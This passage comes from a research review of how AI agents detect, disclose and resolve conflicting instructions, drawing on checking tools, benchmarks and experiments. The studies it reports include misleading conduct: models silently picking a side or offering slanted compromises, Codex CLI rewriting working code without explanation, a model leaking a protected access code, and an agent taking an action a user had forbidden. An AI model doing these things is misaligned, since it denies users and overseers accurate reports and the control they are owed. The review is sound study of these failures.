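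The figure of 20 out of 21 also has no independent check. Mason's hand-labelled patterns are both the result and the standard for judging it. Nobody else labelled the prompt, so there is no estimate of how many conflicts the method missed or how many of its findings another reader would reject.

In the other part of Arbiter, a series of language models read each prompt and noted anything interesting. Each model received the earlier findings and an instruction not to repeat them. The series produced 152 findings across the three prompts for 27 cents, not counting one pass that Mason ran on a subscription. One finding was that Gemini CLI lets users save preferences but compresses long conversations into a fixed format with no place for them. Mason concluded that compression would delete the preferences. The paper calls this finding independently confirmed because Google fixed a bug in the same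 compression system, but that bug was an endless loop, and the fix did not address the missing preferences.

In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about the method. The original paper had claimed that human review and agreement between models protected against fabricated findings. But Mason had not recorded verdicts on individual findings, and the models could not confirm one another's findings because they had been told not to repeat them. That instruction alone could have made different models report different kinds of problem, so Mason reduced the claim that they find different kinds to a hypothesis. Mason also corrected the statement about the rule for stopping after three models in a row had declined to continue, which Mason had applied in full only to Claude Code. The 152 findings are therefore leads to investigate, with no known error rate.

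Xie and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in the OpenAI Model Spec and validated their findings. Simply prompting a language model to find inconsistencies produced 16 reports, all of them wrong. An agent given the same task made nine reports, also all wrong. The team's own method, VeriSpec, extracts the rules and builds a graph of related ones. It then gives a model each group with the surrounding text, and the model checks whether an inconsistency remains after accounting for exceptions, examples and rules of authority. Five of VeriSpec's 13 reports were correct.

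The verification step accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms. With the same graph but no verification, the model made 221 reports, three of which were correct. VeriSpec cost about $11 for each confirmed inconsistency, and someone still had to reject eight of its 13 reports. But the people who maintain a prompt can reasonably be expected to read 13 reports, though not 221.

### Whether a model can check its own instructions

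Mason argues that a model carrying out contradictory instructions cannot detect the contradiction, because the same judgement it uses to smooth over the inconsistency prevents it from recognizing it. Someone else therefore has to check the prompt.

This is too strong as a claim about what a model can do. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. In ordinary tasks they did so in only 22%, while another 36% mentioned some tension and 42% mentioned nothing. The models could often detect the conflict, but they detected or disclosed it much less often while working. Since 22% of task responses did acknowledge the conflict, a model can sometimes detect and resolve one in the same response. Mason's own project also suggests that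 the claim is too strong, because Claude Opus 4.6 made the first pass over the prompt of Claude Code, a product that runs on Claude models, and found structural contradictions.

A weaker, more plausible version of the claim is that a model is more likely to report a conflict if checking for conflicts is a separate task. OpenAI recommends this arrangement. *Optimize Prompts*, one of its example notebooks for developers, describes an agent that only checks prompts for contradictions. The notebook's sample contradiction is "only use positive numbers" and "include negative examples". These instructions are compatible if "negative examples" means examples of what not to do, so the sample also illustrates the risk of false alarms.

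OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends having the model check the prompt it normally works under. In the guide's example, an event-planning agent is told both to assume a headcount when none is given and to stop and ask for one. The agent alternated between writing long, detailed plans and refusing to plan without more information. The guide advises giving GPT-5.1 the prompt and a set of failed conversations in a separate call, asking which instructions caused the failures, and then using another call to propose small changes.

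The guide is weak evidence that a model can find latent conflicts unaided. The failed conversations show where the problem is, and the sample request for a diagnosis already quotes two of the contradictions. The guide presents its revised rules only as an example of what the model might produce. But it does show a practical way to use the same model in both roles, which Mason's claim would rule out.

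A separate call doesn't guarantee detection either. Neither model in Mitsui's experiment could identify, from the texts alone, the rule that made their code reject decimal numbers. Mitsui then tried an easier test, writing a rule to oppose each existing one and asking the models which rules it conflicted with. Of the eleven pairs that governed tasks in the experiment, one model identified nine and the other five.

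### What static and behavioural checks miss

Static checks take little effort and can cover a whole prompt before anyone uses the agent. But they miss conflicts that depend on facts outside the text, and they cannot show how a model will handle the conflicts they find. For example, a developer might spend a day rewriting the TodoWrite rules and then discover that the model had always treated the ban as an exception.

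A behavioural check runs the agent and examines what it does. Rerunning a saved input exposed the conflict in Mitsui's experiment, but only because that input was a decimal number. The code would probably have passed with a whole number. A behavioural check can also miss a conflict that the model happens to resolve acceptably. The same prompt might then fail with a different model, as the differences between models under Lovable's prompt suggest.

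WIRE combines the two approaches, but its behavioural tests cover only the pairs that its static stage selects, so it never tests a model on a conflict that the encoding misses. A developer could rely less on the encoding by keeping real inputs, especially from past failures, and rerunning them whenever a rule or the model changes. WIRE also costs far more than Arbiter, at about $374 for six prompts, although that is still little for a company with many users.

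Some conflicts involve the agent's tools as well as its rules. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is instructed to issue refunds but has no tool that reports whether the customer has returned the item. If another rule allows refunds only after a return, the agent cannot know when it may issue one. A checker could find this conflict before the agent runs, but only if it reads the tool descriptions as well as the prompt.

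Barke and Murali also propose a monitor that checks each action against what the agent has established so far. In their example, the agent tries to refund an order whose return status is "not shipped", and the monitor blocks the payment and makes the agent plan again. Nobody has to predict which customer will cause the problem, but somebody must have written down that a refund requires a returned item. The monitor can only prevent the wrong payment, so if another rule promises a refund within a day, the agent still has to tell someone that it cannot follow both rules.

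## How well models satisfy many instructions at once, and whether they know when it is impossible

A model can break an instruction because it has too many to keep track of, or because nobody could follow them all at once. Yan and colleagues could not separate these causes in the system prompts they tested. A developer can reduce overload by shortening the prompt or having the model check its work, but a conflict remains until somebody changes an instruction.

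### What overload alone would produce

Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability p, and following one makes it neither more nor less likely to follow another. The probability that it follows all k instructions is then

$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all of ten instructions in 60% of its replies and all of twenty in 36%, even if the instructions are compatible. A developer whose agent follows all twenty rules only a third of the time therefore has little reason to suspect a conflict. A conflict can explain only a shortfall beyond what the number of instructions alone would produce.

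The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Several instructions may depend on the same feature of a reply, so that a model which writes six sentences instead of five breaks all of them at once. Failures then pile up in a few bad replies, and the model follows everything more often than the formula predicts. Conflict has the opposite effect. If following one instruction means breaking another, the failures fall in different replies, and fewer replies follow everything. Without the assumption, the formula gives way to a range:

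$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-k(1-p)\bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all } k)\ \le\ p$$

A model that follows 95% of its instructions on average might follow all ten instructions in a set in anywhere from 50% to 95% of its replies. For a set of twenty, the range is 0% to 95%. It can be 0% because, when some of the twenty conflict, a model can still follow nineteen in every reply, which averages 95%. So a high average does not show that all the instructions can be followed at once.

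The value of p also falls as the number of instructions grows, so a researcher has to measure it in the full prompt. A safer test replaces one of the suspect instructions with one of similar difficulty that doesn't conflict with the others. The load stays the same, so if the model then follows all the instructions much more often, conflict is the likely reason.

### From three instructions to five hundred

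Zhou and colleagues released IFEval, the first widely used test of this kind, in 2023. It has about 500 prompts, each with at most three instructions, drawn from 25 types that a program can check, such as "write more than 400 words". *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the tests that followed. One of them, IFScale (2025), measures how many of up to 500 given words a model includes in a business report. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68%. Most errors at that load were omissions, which suggests overload rather than conflict, since a long enough report can include any 500 words.

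*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) shows that as the number of instructions rose, models' success on single instructions held up fairly well, while the share of replies that followed every instruction fell steadily. Results also depend heavily on the scoring method. According to Kutomanov's review, a language model that judged replies to ten instructions passed 66% of them, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21%.

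Models sometimes lose track of instructions that they could follow. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment that scattered up to six requirements across a 20-turn conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. Repetition cannot resolve a conflict, so if a model follows an instruction after a reminder, the model had probably just lost track of it.

The instructions in Kutomanov's own experiment are designed not to conflict. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only about 18.

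In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, including several from 2026, on prompts with one to twelve constraints. The 36 types of constraint included avoiding a letter, writing a set number of paragraphs, and keeping every word within a certain length. A program checked every reply. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Single constraints met | Prompts with all constraints met | Constraints at which success on the whole prompt falls below half |
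|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.7% | 11.3% | 2 |

Three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often left out the tags meant to mark their answer. The program then scored their whole response, including working notes, so their low scores partly reflect a formatting error.

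With eight constraints, the 15 models together met 41% of individual constraints, and 5.7% of their replies met all eight. If failures were independent, fewer than 0.1% of replies would meet all eight. Most of this difference probably comes from averaging over unequal models. If half the models met each constraint 80% of the time and the other half never did, the average would be 40%, but 8.4% of replies would meet all eight. To avoid this effect, Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints failed together within each model. The average correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relation, so failures were close to independent. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

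These results describe overload because Vasileva first removed incompatible combinations. A program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints, 82% of sets of eight, and 98% of sets of twelve. These rates would not hold for a company's prompt, because constraints on spelling and sentence length conflict far more easily than ordinary office rules. But when a test adds instructions at random without checking them, more of its prompts become impossible as they get longer, and its scores mix overload with conflict.

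Checking instructions in pairs can miss a conflict among three, as with the travel agent's hotel, flight and budget. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives a similar example from writing, with limits on the number of words, sentences, and words per sentence. The study also gives each pair of instructions a conflict score, and found that the average score rose with the number of instructions. The score is based on a count of replies that break at least one of the two instructions, so it can also rise because the model has too many instructions to follow, as the study acknowledges.

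Repeated attempts can help show whether a model failed through a lapse or because the instructions were impossible to satisfy together, since trying again can correct only a lapse. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted the best, they could handle one or two more constraints before their success rate fell below half.

The benchmark *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models in conversations and traced their difficulty to the number of constraints, not to the length of the conversation. But length can matter in longer exchanges. Kutomanov cites another 2026 benchmark, SEQUOR, in which compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns.

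### Coding agents with dozens of rules

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) measures the same gap in coding agents. It tested eight models on 217 programming tasks, each with instructions from several sources, such as the system prompt, the user's request, project files and tool descriptions. Each task had an average of 33 yes-or-no checks. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of the tasks.

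Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, passed 86% of the checks and passed every check in 28% of tasks. If its failures were independent, it would pass all 33 checks in fewer than 1% of tasks. Some checks did not apply in every run, but even with 16 checks, independent failures would give only about 8%, so the failures must have clustered. One reason is that some kinds of instruction were much harder than others. In one of the three coding tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 98% of the checks on stored project notes and 68% of those on skill files, which describe how to do particular jobs.

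Ding and colleagues also read the instructions in each task to make sure they were consistent. They could have missed a latent conflict this way, but the models' failures can be explained without one. When the team told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of tasks the models passed in full rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, so the models could evidently have followed many of the instructions they had broken.

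Scoring errors compound as a model's own errors do. Three language models judged the results, and in a sample their verdicts matched those of human experts 82% of the time. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of correct checks, with each error independent of the others, an agent that did everything right would be scored as passing all 33 checks in only 18% of tasks.

Each task in a separate set of 32 contains one deliberate contradiction, such as a system prompt that forbids emoji and a user who demands them. These are mostly surface contradictions, and one is not a contradiction, since a model can explain something in detail in under 300 words. The researchers did not rank the sources of instructions, and recorded which one each model followed. All eight models favoured both the system prompt and the user's request over project files. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, they followed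 the user in 40% to 64% of cases. Their choices also depended on the content of the instructions. When the system prompt forbade a command that discards recent work and the user asked for it, six models never ran it, but ChatGLM-4.6 always did.

This scoring leaves out whether the model told the user about the contradiction. In one case, the system prompt required English, but the user asked for Chinese and said they could not read English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user that its rules required English. MiniMax-M2.1 answered in Chinese without mentioning the rule. The score records only that the first model followed the system prompt and the second followed the user. ConInstruct, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, does measure whether models report the conflict.

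*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, November 2026) examined real projects instead of constructed tasks. Many projects have a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of a session. The team linked versions of these files to 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Language models extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one. The team could test 2,053 instructions on at least one commit that touched a relevant type of file.

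On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed most instructions either always (54.4%) or never (37.3%). They followed the remaining 8.3% some of the time.

Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were followed either every time or never. Random lapses under a heavy load would produce far fewer of these extremes. If agents had a 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, then over five commits they would follow about 8% of instructions every time and 1% never. Most of this split must therefore come from something about the particular instruction or the script that checks it.

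An instruction that agents appear never to follow may conflict with something else, such as the style of the existing code, or the script that checks it may be faulty. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 scripts and found that only 71% correctly implemented their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, so an agent could follow the rule and still fail the check. An instruction that agents always follow may have had no effect, because they might have written the code that way anyway. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Since each script checks only one instruction, the data do not show which of the ignored instructions, if any, conflicted with others.

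### Problems that have no solution

None of these scores shows whether a model would recognize an impossible set of instructions. Logic puzzles offer clearer evidence, because a program can establish in advance whether a solution exists. Suppose a host has four instructions: serve tea or coffee; if you serve tea, also serve coffee; if you serve coffee, also serve tea; and do not serve both. With t for tea and c for coffee, the instructions are

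$$(t \lor c) \land (\neg t \lor c) \land (t \lor \neg c) \land (\neg t \lor \neg c)$$

The host has four options, and each breaks a different instruction, so the four instructions form a minimal conflicting set.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models larger formulas of this kind. They took formulas with no solution and made small edits to each, such as reversing one condition, until it had one. This produced 70 pairs of nearly identical formulas for each size. Their score gives credit only when a model is right about both members of a pair:

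$$ADR = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl(\text{both formulas in pair } i \text{ classified correctly}\bigr)$$

A model that labels every formula satisfiable is right half the time but gets no pairs right. Most of the models leaned toward answering "satisfiable". At 25 variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of about 50%, and many got fewer than 20% of the pairs right. GPT-5, released in 2025, got 79% of the pairs right. At 50 variables it got 35% right, and only about a fifth of its runs finished.

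Success on solvable problems is weak evidence that a model can recognize unsolvable ones. A model can show that a formula has a solution by finding one and checking it clause by clause. To show that none exists, it has to rule out every combination of values, and 25 true-or-false variables have more than 33 million. A proof can rule out many combinations at once, but failing to find a solution doesn't prove that there is none. A test with only solvable problems also never penalizes a model for assuming that a solution exists.

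In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B, an older open model, answered correctly on 52.6% of the harder formulas that had a solution and 15.9% of those that had none. It claimed to have a solution for 80% of the impossible ones. Any such solution must break at least one clause, so checking it properly would have exposed the mistake.

The same tendency appears in planning, where a system must find a series of actions that reaches a goal. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), systems built on models such as GPT-4o recognized that no plan existed in 32 of 360 runs on impossible tasks, or 8.9%. They wrongly reported that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, so their reports of impossibility were rare but nearly always correct. Of the 22 correct reports made when the system planned without acting, 13 came from a single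 task, in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. When the systems acted step by step, they usually continued until they attempted an action whose requirements were not met.

Some models make the opposite error and treat solvable problems as impossible. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models return an empty answer when a problem had no solution. Several models that scored well on the impossible problems also returned the empty answer on many solvable ones, and some did so more often as the problems got larger, so they were responding to difficulty rather than impossibility. When the prompt no longer offered an empty answer, most models' success on impossible problems fell sharply. An agent's instructions seldom mention that they might be impossible, so a score from a prompt that offers this option probably overstates how often the agent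 would object unprompted.

Training can somewhat improve a model's ability to recognize unsolvable problems. Zebra Logic puzzles ask the solver to match people with their attributes using clues. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a model's detection of unsolvable Zebra Logic puzzles rose from 36.0% to 47.3% after training on such problems.

Newer models solve far harder problems, but the tests often contain only solvable ones. *SCHEDBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 61.5% of the benchmark's problems, with success ranging from 4.8% to 98.0% depending on the type. An invalid schedule for a solvable problem does not show how the model would handle a staff roster that nobody could fill. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%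 of a sample of 50 in October. On 14 of those 50, it reached its output limit before giving an answer. A model that reaches its limit cannot conclude that the puzzle is impossible, because it might only need more time.

Vasileva's benchmark tests ordinary writing instructions with 444 prompts that contain a provable contradiction. Some contradictions are easy to see, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". Others require some counting, such as writing three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Models were consistent about which instruction they broke. When a required word contained a banned letter, they nearly always kept the word. Hiding the contradiction among two to six harmless constraints made little difference to that choice. But the scoring program checked only the text that the models wrote, so a model would have earned no credit for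 explaining the contradiction. Coding tasks with impossible tests pose a similar scoring problem, since passing can be evidence that the model broke an instruction.

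## Why models notice a conflict and do not act on it

Vasileva's scoring program gave no credit for explaining a contradiction, which is only one of the things an agent has to do about a conflict. When the lawyers need thirty hours to clear a reply, the mail assistant must notice that it cannot follow both rules, choose what to do, do it, and tell the company which rule it is breaking.

Suppose a company tells a model to reply quickly and to get approval before sending, and ranks approval above speed. The model can fail at several points. It may never connect the two rules. It may notice the conflict and still choose to send the reply without approval. It may decide to wait and then send the reply anyway. Or it may correctly wait but report that everything went to plan.

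### Finding a conflict when asked

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured whether models notice a conflict separately from whether they tell the user about it. They wrote 100 short tasks, such as emailing a software developer to request a product demonstration, and had GPT-4o add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints, each contradicting one already in the task. Two annotators corrected the results, and a third removed unreasonable items. The team made 864 instructions with a single conflict each by adding one new constraint at a time to the end of a task.

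In the detection test, a model had to answer yes or no to whether an instruction contained conflicting constraints. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average F1 score, 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.3%. The scores conceal a difference in how the two models erred. For each type of conflict,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{conflicts found}}{\text{conflicts found} + \text{conflicts present} + \text{false alarms}}$$

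Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict. A model gets that score if it finds all 100 conflicts and wrongly flags 26 of the 100 conflict-free instructions, since 200/226 is 88.5%. All nine types use the same conflict-free instructions, so the same calculation gives the counts behind the other published scores.

| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts found within one type of constraint, of 600 | Conflicts found across types, of 264 | False alarms, of 100 |
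|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 560 | 234 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% | 591 | 261 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 565 | 177 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 537 | 196 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 596 | 260 | 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only 12 conflicts but raised three times as many false alarms as DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 1.5 Pro found nearly every conflict by answering yes most of the time. A program that always answered yes would score about 67% on most types. Some of the false alarms may be real conflicts, because people checked the original instructions by reading them and could have missed one.

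Most models had more trouble detecting conflicts between constraints of different types than between constraints of the same type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 95 of 100 conflicts between two keyword constraints, but only 47 of 100 between a keyword constraint and a phrase constraint. This is probably because two constraints of the same type usually mention the same thing, as in "include the keyword 'like'" and "avoid using the keyword 'like'". If one constraint bans the word "unforgettable" and another requires the opening "Embark on an unforgettable journey", the model has to notice that the phrase contains the banned word. Other pairs require it to recognize that "Thank you for your business" expresses gratitude. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not have this difficulty. Its F1 score was slightly lower for constraints of different types only because those sets contain fewer conflicts, so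 the same number of false alarms lowers the score more.

These are still mostly surface contradictions. A few take arithmetic, such as five paragraphs of at least 80 words each in an email of at most 300 words, but the annotators revised anything debatable, and He and colleagues left conflicts that need several steps of reasoning or common sense to future work. The layout also makes the conflicts easier to detect, because the conflicting constraint always comes last, often after a sentence that reads like an ending, and the conflict-free instructions have nothing added. Adding a compatible constraint to those would make the comparison fairer. A model that fails this test would probably miss latent conflicts as well, but a score of 90% is weak evidence of how many latent conflicts it would find.

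### Noticing without telling

He and colleagues also gave six models the conflicting instructions as ordinary tasks. GPT-4o had found 85% of the conflicts when asked, but when a task contained one or two, it wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it named the conflict, resolved it and went ahead. The Claude models reported conflicts more often when a task contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of tasks with one or two conflicts and 64% of tasks with five or six.

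This gap does not prove that the models noticed the conflicts and did not mention them. A question about conflicts prompts a model to check for them, but a model writing an email may never compare the two sentence counts. The same doubt applies to the incompatible personas in *Silent Arbitration*, which models acknowledged far more often in direct checks than in task answers. The direct checks also concerned the personas in general, while a particular task may allow a model to follow both.

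Instead of disclosing the conflict, the models took one side in 45% of answers and offered a compromise in 30%. About a third of the compromises leaned one way. When the prompt made a model both buyer and seller, 62% of its compromises favoured the buyer. These answers could easily mislead a user, because an answer that looks balanced gives little reason to suspect that the model had incompatible instructions.

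Models' written reasoning gives better evidence that they can notice a conflict and leave it out of the answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents received corrupted results from a search or code-execution tool. When they adopted the corrupted content, they warned the user in 4.2% of final answers. But two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the code runs where they adopted corrupted content. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of its available reasoning summaries for search, and none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

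*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and answers in Gemini and two open models. Most commonly, though, the model registered no conflict and followed a misleading document. Both studies concern conflicting facts, so the proportions may differ for conflicting instructions.

An agent that acts through tools may not mention a conflict because its only output is the tool call. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested three open models on 52 scenarios in which a stored note about the user's wishes contradicts a developer's written procedure. In one scenario, the note gives an old server address for deployments, but the procedure requires a new one. In 887 runs the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 98.8% of those it wrote no text alongside the call. Across all 1,383 runs, the models did not disclose the conflict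 in 89% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Pandey's program recognized disclosures by their wording, so it may have missed some unusually phrased warnings, but this cannot explain the runs without any text. Developers who want such an agent to report conflicts have to give it a place to write the report.

### Deciding correctly and acting otherwise

An agent can also reach the right decision and then not carry it out. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave three reasoning models a system instruction, up to eight rounds of unrelated conversation, and then a lower-priority user request that conflicted with the instruction. Whenever a model broke the instruction, an evaluator model read its reasoning to find where it had first gone wrong.

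When Qwen3.6-35B failed with no conversation between the two instructions, it had usually recognized both but ranked them wrongly. In longer conversations, it more often overlooked the system instruction. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety instructions, its reasoning reached the right decision but its reply did not follow it. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it, and the user asked for pseudocode of the model's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the code, then included it in the pseudocode. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but here it at least shows that the model had identified the relevant rule.

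A smaller experiment measures recognition and compliance separately, without relying on the model's reasoning. A system prompt required Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for French. After one round of unrelated conversation, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and after eight rounds it never did. But when the researchers separately asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether its reply had broken one, it was nearly always right, however long the conversation.

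Developers can use this by running the separate check every time and giving the model the result. Kariyappa and Suh tested two such checks. One examined the incoming request while the model produced its main answer, and added 17% to the median waiting time. The other examined the finished draft and added 48%. Checking the draft reduced violations of rules about wording and format by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. The checks worked less well against an attacker who kept adjusting the request. The request check had correctly flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model broke the instruction despite receiving a specific warning.

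### Following an outdated instruction file

A team that replaces `print` with a logging system may leave an instruction in its CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file to use `print`. Outdated instructions like this are probably common. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since they were added.

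Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asks for one convention and the existing code consistently uses another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal errors. For each kind, the instruction file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's preference for one convention could not decide the overall result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the conventions. Each agent worked on every project twice without changes and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

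The sentence begins with cases where documentation and code disagree. In those cases, the agent is to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that follow the code | Runs that report the conflict, of 80 | Runs that rewrite existing code, of 80 | Runs that pass the tests, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
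| Claude Code | no | 7.5% | 79 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude Code | yes | 94.4% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Codex CLI | no | 0.8% | 2 | 20 | 63 |
| Codex CLI | yes | 88.3% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code reported the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex CLI followed the file without comment in 60 runs. In the other 20, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code and no agent rewrote anything.

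Claude Code may not have chosen as badly as these figures suggest. The feature requests didn't mention conventions, so they didn't show which source was out of date. A file that specifies `print` when every module uses logging might be a leftover, or it might describe a change the team has agreed on but not yet made. An agent that follows the written instruction and reports the difference lets the user correct it easily. Codex CLI's behaviour is harder to defend, because the user asked for a feature and received a rewritten project, usually without being told why.

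For the same reason, the sentence could be harmful in another project. If a team has just decided to store money as whole cents and recorded that decision in the file, an agent given the sentence would keep writing the old decimal arithmetic. The second half of the sentence would at least make it report the mismatch, and probably also explains Codex CLI's rise from 2 reports to 80. Xu and Wu didn't test the two halves separately.

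### Why the file won

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how agents receive the two sources. The agent's software inserts the instruction file into a user message as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a hostile web page cannot redirect an agent by containing commands. On this account, the agent treats an outdated line in the instruction file as an instruction, and the code that contradicts it only as information. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction. The agent then has to choose between two instructions, and only the new one addresses a disagreement between file and code.

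The results fit this explanation, but also others. An agent might prefer the file because it states a rule in words, while the code only shows a habit. An explicit sentence about which source to follow would reverse that preference too. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could deliver the same file as tool output or paste the existing code into the user's message.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) came close to running the first of these tests in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, in the same workspace as code that broke some of them. Coding tools do not normally load a file with that name as instructions, so the agents presumably read it through a tool, just as they read the code. The agents still followed the file on every contested point in all 39 trials, even when it prescribed the worse practice. This counts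 against an explanation based on how the text arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading was responsible.

Code may also be a weak guide on its own. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed the standard and left only code that demonstrated the better practice. Agents followed that practice in 33% of decisions, compared with 100% when a standard agreed with the code and 0% when a standard required the worse practice. Xu and Wu had no condition without an instruction file, so some of the choices that went against the code might have gone against it even without the file. Claude Code's decisions also depended partly on what was at stake, since it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration. Training to rank instructions above tool output is probably part of the explanation,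 but neither study shows how large a part.

### What a ranking settles

The extra sentence is a small ranking. Developers rely on larger ones, and in most products their system prompt outranks the user. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ranking in *Control Illusion* on six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used pairs of conflicting constraints, such as a system prompt that asked for at least 300 words and a user message that asked for fewer than 50. When given only one of the constraints, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt's constraint in 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model.

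Models that mentioned the clash did not always make the right choice. With the plainest prompts, Llama 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies, and in those replies it followed the user more often than the system prompt. When GPT-4o mentioned a clash, it almost never followed the user's constraint alone, but about half the time its reply met neither constraint. A reply in both French and English would count as meeting neither, so some of these replies were probably attempts to satisfy both.

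Newer models do much better with two ranks, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests whether the skill extends to twelve. The prompt gives each instruction a visible number and includes the rule that the lower number wins. A coding task might include a rank 3 instruction to use tabs, a rank 7 instruction to use two-space indentation and a rank 9 instruction to use four-space indentation. The model passes only if its program works and follows every winning instruction. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks. Human checks of the material suggest that at least 80% was attainable.

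Part of the shortfall comes from the overload that any long list produces. To separate this from the difficulty of ranking, the researchers held the number of winning instructions constant and increased the ranks from six, with no conflicts, to twelve, with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, but the total number of instructions also rose, so the models had more to read as well as more to rank. In another test, the researchers changed the numbers slightly without changing their order, which should make no difference, yet GPT-5.4's result flipped between pass and fail on 16% of tasks. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

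These conflicts are all easy to recognize. Tabs and two spaces are obviously incompatible, and the prompt warns that some instructions may conflict. A ranking settles which of two instructions should win, but only after an agent has recognized that they conflict. If the company ranks legal approval above speed, the mail assistant still has to work out at hour two that clearance will come too late. Otherwise it has no reason to consult the ranking, and the customer hears nothing. A ranking also doesn't help when rules have equal authority, as most of the rules that WIRE pairs within a single system prompt do.

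A ranking can also do harm in cases it wasn't written for. In some of Pandey's scenarios, a user had prohibited an action, such as migrating a database without approval, but a procedure required it. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28% of runs. When Pandey added a general rule that written procedures take precedence over stored memories, the rate rose to 90%, even though the rule didn't mention permissions. Across all the scenarios, the model also stopped to ask less often, in 11 runs compared with 31 before.

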